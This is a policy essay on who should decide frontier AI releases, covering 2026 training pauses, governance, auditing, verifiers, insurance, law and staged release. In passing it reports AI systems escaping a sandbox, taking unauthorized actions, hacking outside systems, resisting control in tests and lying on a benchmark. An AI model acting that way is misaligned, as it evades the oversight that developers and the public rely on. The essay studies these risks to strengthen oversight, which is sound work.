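Any developer can call itself careful, so the claim is poor evidence. Restraint that requires a sacrifice is better evidence, if a careless developer would seldom make that sacrifice. Suppose again that half of developers are careful, and a careful one would make a certain sacrifice 60% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. Seeing the sacrifice raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 86%. If the sacrifice were small enough that half of careless developers would make it too, the probability would rise only to 55%.

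OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, OpenAI first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links OpenAI's decision to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to 刘, OpenAI stopped for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models meant for deployment. Some of that work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

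About two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Set criteria like these are useful because they make it harder for impatient managers to declare the problem solved.

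Both companies had just suffered embarrassing incidents, so a careless developer might have paused too. Outsiders also couldn't see much of what happened. 刘 quotes readers who called OpenAI's security work a black box and wondered whether other companies would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs. OpenAI's pause also didn't delay its nearest product for long. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, which Siddiqui (2026) mentions in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

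Anthropic's second delay is more informative, because no incident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the chief executive's explanation that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused model launches.

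Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

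In the same essay, Lifland thinks more highly of another step, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of very fast AI progress, the group expects the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

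If the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by two or three days of progress, a careless company might well accept that for the publicity. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replies that the company announced the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a sham. A third points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a more lasting sacrifice than the delay.

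Keeping a finished model off the market should cost more, because the company gives up immediate sales. Anthropic had no plan in August to release Model 2. This is evidence of caution towards the public, but the company used the model heavily for its own engineering, so it still had much of the benefit and the risks of internal use.

Google is harder to judge. Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, so Google had not announced one by the start of September. We can't tell from its silence whether it had no comparable incident, paused without saying so, or was less willing to stop.

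In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes disappoints, and adds that the best available company can still not be good enough. This seems to fit the evidence from 2026, which gives better grounds for ranking developers than for concluding that any of them has earned the right to take an irreversible step alone.

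### Doubts from employees and outsiders

Employees can see more of a company's disposition than the public can. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

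Researchers and employees among the sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, a company could employ hundreds of careful people and still make careless decisions, because its disposition depends on the people with the authority to release a model.

Mills' report has the usual limits of anonymous sourcing. Interviews with two dozen people can't establish what share of the staff agrees with them, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Neither company had released the models in question. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal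 doesn't make it safe.

The second remark matters because some people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would prevent misuse by customers, but the company would face even less outside scrutiny while its own staff gave the model more and more to do.

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

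According to Constantin, the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning of its dangers, weakening its safety policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The number of signatures is weak evidence about the company's tests, since few of the signatories have inside knowledge of Anthropic. They also signed for different reasons, as some are safety researchers who want AI development to stop and some are accelerationists who want it to go faster. The statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. It doesn't claim that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than other companies' models. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise describes the target as the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

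The second charge deserves the most attention here because anyone can check it. The signatories say the safety pledges were weakened "quietly", which is unfair in this case because Anthropic published the new policy and gave its reason. But the company did drop a promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind, and the reason it gave is the main argument for letting a careful developer proceed when the evidence is not good enough.

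### When a worse developer would go ahead anyway

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe.

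The original promise held the company's safeguards to a fixed standard. The argument from competitors changes the question in premise A by comparing the world where Anthropic goes ahead with the world where only its rivals do. A release could then be justified even if its own risk were above any limit the public would accept.

Say a rival's next model carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, and a careful developer's own release would add 1%. It's tempting to conclude that the careful developer should go ahead because 1% is less than 4%. But the rival is still there, and the total rises to about 5%. It falls below the original 4% only if the careful developer's release reduces the rival's risk to less than about 3%, a cut of about a quarter. In general, the release must cut the rival's risk by a share larger than

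the risk that the release adds ÷ the rival's risk

If a developer has underestimated its own risk and the release actually adds 2%, the release would need to halve the rival's risk to offset this. If the rival were just as careful as the developer, with each posing a 1% risk, the release would have to eliminate the rival's risk entirely. Small errors in how a developer judges itself or its rivals can therefore reverse the conclusion.

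Amodei uses the name "Race to the Top" for how a company might bring about such a cut. Rivals adopt safety techniques that a careful company publishes, and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

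Anthropic has plausibly influenced its rivals in this way. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But these effects come mostly from being a leading company with good practices, and only a small part could depend on any one release. For example, Anthropic can publish a monitoring technique without releasing the model it monitors.

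The argument from competitors is even weaker when a developer publishes its model's weights. A hosted model might at least take customers and revenue from a careless rival, but the rival can download published weights, study them, build on them and catch up.

Another version of the argument holds that the developer's own release adds almost nothing, because someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. As with gpt-oss, this is reasonable if the other model is already public. If the developer is only predicting that a rival will publish, it can wait and release its own model after the rival does, though it will lose some sales. If the rival never publishes, the developer will have avoided causing a harm it thought was inevitable.

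### The same argument from every developer

An article in Lawfare objects that each frontier developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, even though that belief can't be true of all of them.

Five developers might each believe that their own release carries a 1% risk and that each of the others carries a 4% risk. If all five actually carry a 4% risk, and the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 18%. Each developer would contribute equally to that risk while believing its own release was safer than the others.

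A developer can reply that an argument isn't false merely because others misuse it. One of the five may really be the most careful, and it would be odd if that company had to leave the field because the other four overestimated how careful they were. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help the public, who hear the same argument from all five. To rely on the argument, they would need evidence that a careless developer couldn't have produced just as easily. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Because the condition is the company's own belief, the promise's reliability depends on how well the company judges its own work.

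Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer to slow down together. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A joint pause would avoid the argument from competitors, but it faces what Bostrom and colleagues describe as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a pause works only when all five developers join, and each independently refuses with probability 10%, there is again a 41% chance that it fails. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked for a six-month pause on training. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Lawfare notes that no company paused.

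Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, the group would have development resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Under this plan, competition could justify ending a pause after other options had failed, but not refusing to begin one.

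### Whether going ahead speeds up the race

The example with a 4% rival left out that a strong release can frighten a rival into hurrying and testing less. If this raised the rival's risk from 4% to 4.4%, the careful developer's good influence would have to cut that risk by about 32%, instead of 25%, to break even.

Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, and that a company can encourage good practices to some extent without leading, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026) presses both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race in both senses, and that it could set much of that example from second place.

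RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with illustrative figures: perhaps about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. On those figures, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. But if Anthropic had only a one-in-four chance of getting there first, taking part would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. If taking part also made everyone hurry, and this lowered both of the original figures by five points, the gain would disappear.

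The usual reply is that one more developer barely affects the speed of a race already under way among several others. This reply is stronger for a company in fifth place than for one at the front, whose releases show everyone else what is possible. The number of serious rivals is also open to dispute. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another LessWrong post, doubts that Elon Musk's xAI is close to the frontier, since it sells much of its computing power to Anthropic. The post also suggests that Musk might cooperate if someone became serious about pausing.

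A lead over competitors helps safety mainly if the developer uses it for safety work. CA23 believes that Anthropic means to do this by building the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pausing for alignment research. But CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month by then, which is very little time for a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Even when a developer's lead is short, a pause won't necessarily let a rival overtake it, so the argument from competitors doesn't show that every unilateral delay is futile. Anthropic has now postponed a major training run by at least six weeks, and if Lifland's group is right, it lost only two or three days of progress. A developer can use such a delay for security and alignment work. A longer delay, or one that also stopped research, would set it back further.

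## Who should decide, and under what checks

If every developer can argue that it is careful enough to go ahead, outsiders need a way to check that claim and to stop the release if the claim is false. Premise C, that others can rely on how the developer selects and interprets its evidence, is easier to accept when someone with different interests helps with both. Proposals differ in who checks the evidence, who pays for the checking, and whether the checker can block a release.

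### Who can block a release inside a company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about it afterwards. The trust is designed to choose a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees could replace directors who allowed a reckless release, but if the company had published the model's weights, the new directors couldn't take them back. thezvi points out that the trustees had not used their right to request an outside review of the August risk report, and thinks they should next time.

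At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse their decision. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. The public knows little about how the committee uses this power. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single release.

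Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. It doesn't commit the company to one particular body, so outsiders can't tell in advance which body could block a release.

A committee with a veto still depends on what the staff tell it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI) addresses this by calling for controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Managers would find it harder to mislead a committee that also hears from the auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed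 the accord on September 29. But it is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

### When a company interprets its own rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

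OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. Two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that is skilled at hacking but can't work alone for long has fewer chances to act against its developer. But the company also said it had no robust way to measure this kind of autonomy. It therefore made the safeguards depend on a condition it couldn't test well, then proceeded as though the model didn't meet it.

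Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the argument as soon as it called its own wording ambiguous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading a commitment in light of its purpose, as the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. OpenAI would then have had to explain why a model with dangerous hacking skills didn't need the safeguards while its autonomy was uncertain.

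A precise numerical limit doesn't prevent disputes over whether it applies. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing that version of the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

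Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. thezvi expects that a leading company would move or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically wasn't. If that is right, outsiders are relying mostly on the company's judgement, whatever is in its framework.

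### Tests and stopping rules fixed in advance

A developer can limit its own discretion before it has any results. It could write down which tests it will run, what counts as a pass, how often it may retrain and retest, and what it will do if the model fails, then deposit the document with an outsider.

Suppose again that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. The developer runs three independent tests. If it has committed to releasing the model only after three passes, that result has a likelihood ratio of 19³, or about 6,900, in favor of safety. If it can release the model after any single pass without reporting the other results, the ratio is about 7. The same tests therefore provide almost a thousand times stronger evidence when the developer commits to the three-pass rule beforehand. Under that rule, about 14% of safe models fail at least one test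 and need further investigation.

A company that commits to its safety tests in advance can't choose them after seeing the results. It can still choose easy tests, though, and nobody can specify a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. So staff should be free to add tests later, as long as they also report the results of the originally planned tests. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a pending release depends on it.

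A developer's safety evidence is more reliable if different people build and judge the model. A team that has spent a year on a model tends to see a bad score as a fault in the test, and if it knows the tests, it may train the model to pass them. A company can keep some tests secret from the training team, have the judges report to the board, and make sure their pay doesn't depend on the launch date. The judges would still work for the company and probably own shares in it. Boeing employees were in a similar position when they checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

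Staff objections are another internal check, but only if someone has to consider them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Protecting objectors from dismissal doesn't oblige anyone to act on their warnings. A company could also send any written objection to the board committee and the outside evaluators, and hold an irreversible release until someone with authority answers it in writing. One stubborn employee could then delay a release, but requiring an answer within a week or so would keep the delay short.

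### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They are meant to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Six METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they use the company's equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

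This arrangement should reduce selective disclosure more than any review of a finished report could. A company can hide a bad result when outsiders don't know whether it ran the test, but someone who works in the building and can search its records has a fair chance of finding out.

Donations fund METR, though AI companies also give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator can depend on a company without owning its shares or taking its money. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it ran its pilot exercise in early 2026. It contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this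 is a good sign, but readers can't tell how many other judgement calls favoured a company.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, and people would probably assume the worst.

Outside access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If someone stole a developer's weights through an evaluator, the check itself would have caused an irreversible deployment. Having evaluators work on the developer's own machines reduces this risk but makes them more dependent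 on the developer.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader system in which outside auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The proposal dates from January and covers the whole company, including internal deployment, security and how it makes safety decisions. It describes four AI Assurance Levels:

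- At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess one particular system.
- At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company.
- At level 3, they take still less for granted.
- At level 4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

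Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This matters for premise C because, if auditors can't yet rule out important deception, a favourable audit still depends partly on the developer's honesty. Relying on that honesty may be acceptable for a hosted model that the company can withdraw, but it is hard to accept for published weights.

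Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on their clients. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which it stops being valid, because a change to the model can make the findings out of date within days.

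Auditors need a definite standard to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives this as the main reason to worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop standards. Gallagher makes the related point that an audit is worth little if it checks only whether a company followed an undemanding rule it wrote itself.

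Some of the safety evidence would, if published, help people build weapons or train dangerous models faster, which is why Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone can't be enough. A workable compromise would be to publish the methods, the number of tests and the reasoning, and to show the dangerous details to several evaluators who don't work for one another. The public would then have to trust that the evaluators weren't all wrong in the same way, which is easier than trusting a single evaluator.

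### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Some legislators want the state to set safety outcomes and license independent private organisations, which would compete to certify developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions of this scheme. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed this session.

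Private verifiers may understand the technology better than officials do, and competition gives them a reason to keep up. But in most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the verifier, so a strict verifier risks losing customers.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to honest verifiers. Suppose a developer could apply to Connecticut's five verifiers one after another, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model. The developer would again have a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model certified. Assigning one verifier at random and making its decision final would cut that chance to 10%.

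The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of this kind on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors in the reformed group were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and faced spot checks. They were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, although smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a model's aims.

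The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. Developers would pay the premiums, but the insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. It would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless companies more, whereas a verifier has an incentive to please the developer that pays it.

Compulsory insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a release has a 0.5% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, and the law requires $50 billion of cover. The expected harm is $250 billion, but the insurer's expected payout is only $250 million, so the premium would reflect about a thousandth of the danger. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has yet occurred. They could price the risks of data breaches and faulty medical advice well while charging almost nothing for the catastrophic risk in premise A.

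### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no published US federal, California, New York or European Union law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties of frontier developers | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | No approval needed; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
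| New York (RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | No approval needed; fines |
| European Union (AI Act) | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | No approval needed, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing and the voluntary White House Accord | No published power to block a release |

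The state laws make a company's own promises enforceable, which gives it a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in June.

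The European Union's power to order a recall is the strongest in the table. It works well for a hosted model. If the weights have been published, a company could comply by taking down its own copy, but everyone else's copies would keep working.

American federal policy is harder to describe, because much of it is secret. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said in August that the framework was complete but wouldn't disclose its contents. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would see the details, and smaller developers complained in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation,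 an advocacy group, wrote the same month that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). If so, the government already blocks some releases, but nobody outside can check whether it blocks the right ones.

### Government approval before release

Amodei has asked for a formal version of this power. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards, and compared the idea to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the details of most of them:

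1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check that safety practices work as the company describes.
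4. **Speed limits.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next AI with little to slow it down.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would stop models that reached capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions, and would leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but according to Parekh they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

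Government approval takes the final decision away from the developer. Officials gain nothing from the company's sales, and taxpayers or a levy on the industry would pay for the work. But officials have interests too. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which gives his administration a reason to approve models quickly. Another government might delay a model because its developer had criticised the president, or approve one because the army wanted it. A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuses easier to spot, but the public could see none of these in the secret August framework.

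Governments may also lack the staff to judge a developer's safety case. NIST, the federal standards agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that it can measure the models' full capabilities. This is a respectable start, but judging a whole safety case is harder than testing a model.

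Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would check very little. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. ARI would let private assessors take over gradually, but only with government approval, and the government could always act if they failed.

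The agency's deadline for reviewing a release should depend on whether the developer can undo it. In the earlier example, one more test was worth a delay of almost three months before an irreversible release, but only four or five days if the developer would probably catch and undo the harm. A two-month review would therefore make sense for published weights but waste time for a hosted model. If the agency misses the deadline, that could reasonably count as permission to release a hosted model, but it should count as refusal for published weights, because otherwise the most dangerous releases would get through whenever the agency was busiest.

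### Keeping the release reversible

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by releasing a model in stages and keeping the ability to shut it down. It might give the model first to its own safety staff, then to a few vetted customers, then to the public through its own servers, and only much later consider publishing the weights. Before each stage, it would write down what results it needs to see, how long the stage must last, and what would make it return the model to an earlier stage.

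Each stage has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. A trial needs about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Monitoring has to be in place before the trial starts so that someone notices any harm. Stages do little to expose a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm, which is a reason for each one to expand what the model is allowed to do as well as who can use it.

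To remain able to shut a model down, a developer needs control of the servers, an older model ready to take over, and customers who can manage for a while without either model. It could test this by switching the new model off for an hour every month, with notice, and seeing which customers can't cope. A hospital that can't manage without the model because its nurses have left would then find out during a planned test instead of an emergency. The developer could also let any engineer on duty shut the model down but require a committee to restart it, because a mistaken shutdown usually does much less harm than a mistaken decision to keep the model running.

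None of this makes the last stage reversible. Before publishing weights, a developer could let outside specialists retrain the model on the developer's servers and try to make it dangerous, as Wallace and colleagues did inside OpenAI. That would bring in more ideas while the company could still decide against release, but it wouldn't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether the decision-makers understand the case

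All these checks end with a person who says yes or no, often after reading a summary of hundreds of pages. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. Companies work under time pressure, and AI can write coherent-looking documents that no human has thought through.

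A proposal from August would test the decision-maker's understanding. Staff first set out why the safety argument holds together, what evidence supports it, which simplifications it makes and whether they are close enough to the truth, and where it conflicts with other knowledge. The decision-maker then claims in writing to understand four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company framed the decision that way. For each, the decision-maker must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

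An examiner might check whether the chief executive understands Anthropic's misalignment argument by asking what the test results would look like if the claim about covert capabilities were false. Someone who understood the argument would answer that they might look much the same, while someone who had read only the conclusion would probably say that the tests would have failed.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent, and on the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They could write the required statements and devise tests, and doing so led them to improve the safety argument itself. They haven't yet given the tests to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands the case from someone who has merely prepared well. Even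 an executive who understands the case perfectly could take a risk that the public would refuse. The method would be most useful for directors and officials, who can block a release but rarely have the background to know when they should.

### The consent of those at risk

If embedded evaluators, a strict auditor and an informed board all agreed that a developer had selected and interpreted its evidence fairly, Premise C would be true, but the people at risk would still not have agreed to the deployment. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies shouldn't judge on their own how much safety is enough, because everyone bears the risks. Food and drug makers aren't allowed to make that judgment about their own products. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the safety thresholds and check whether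 companies meet them.

A company can reasonably object that nobody asks for everyone's consent to anything. Airlines, for example, fly over villages without asking each resident. But the residents' representatives set the airlines' safety rules, an agency enforces them, a crash would harm a limited number of people, survivors could claim compensation, and most residents can fly too. These conditions largely substitute for individual consent, and an irreversible release by a company that sets its own safety threshold meets hardly any of them.

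Elected legislatures could set the limit on risk, require the developer to produce the evidence, and have someone else decide whether it is good enough. People who opposed the limit would still bear the risk, as they do with dams and power stations. Legislative approval is therefore an imperfect kind of consent, but it is much better than a company's belief that the public would agree if it understood the technology.

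A national government's authority to approve a release ends at its own border. Amodei's plan includes coordination between democracies and, where possible, with authoritarian governments, but no international body can yet approve a release. If a developer published dangerous weights with the US government's permission, it would impose a risk on the rest of the world with the approval of a country that has about 4% of the world's people. If the developer instead offered the same model from its own servers, another government could at least order it to stop serving customers in its country.
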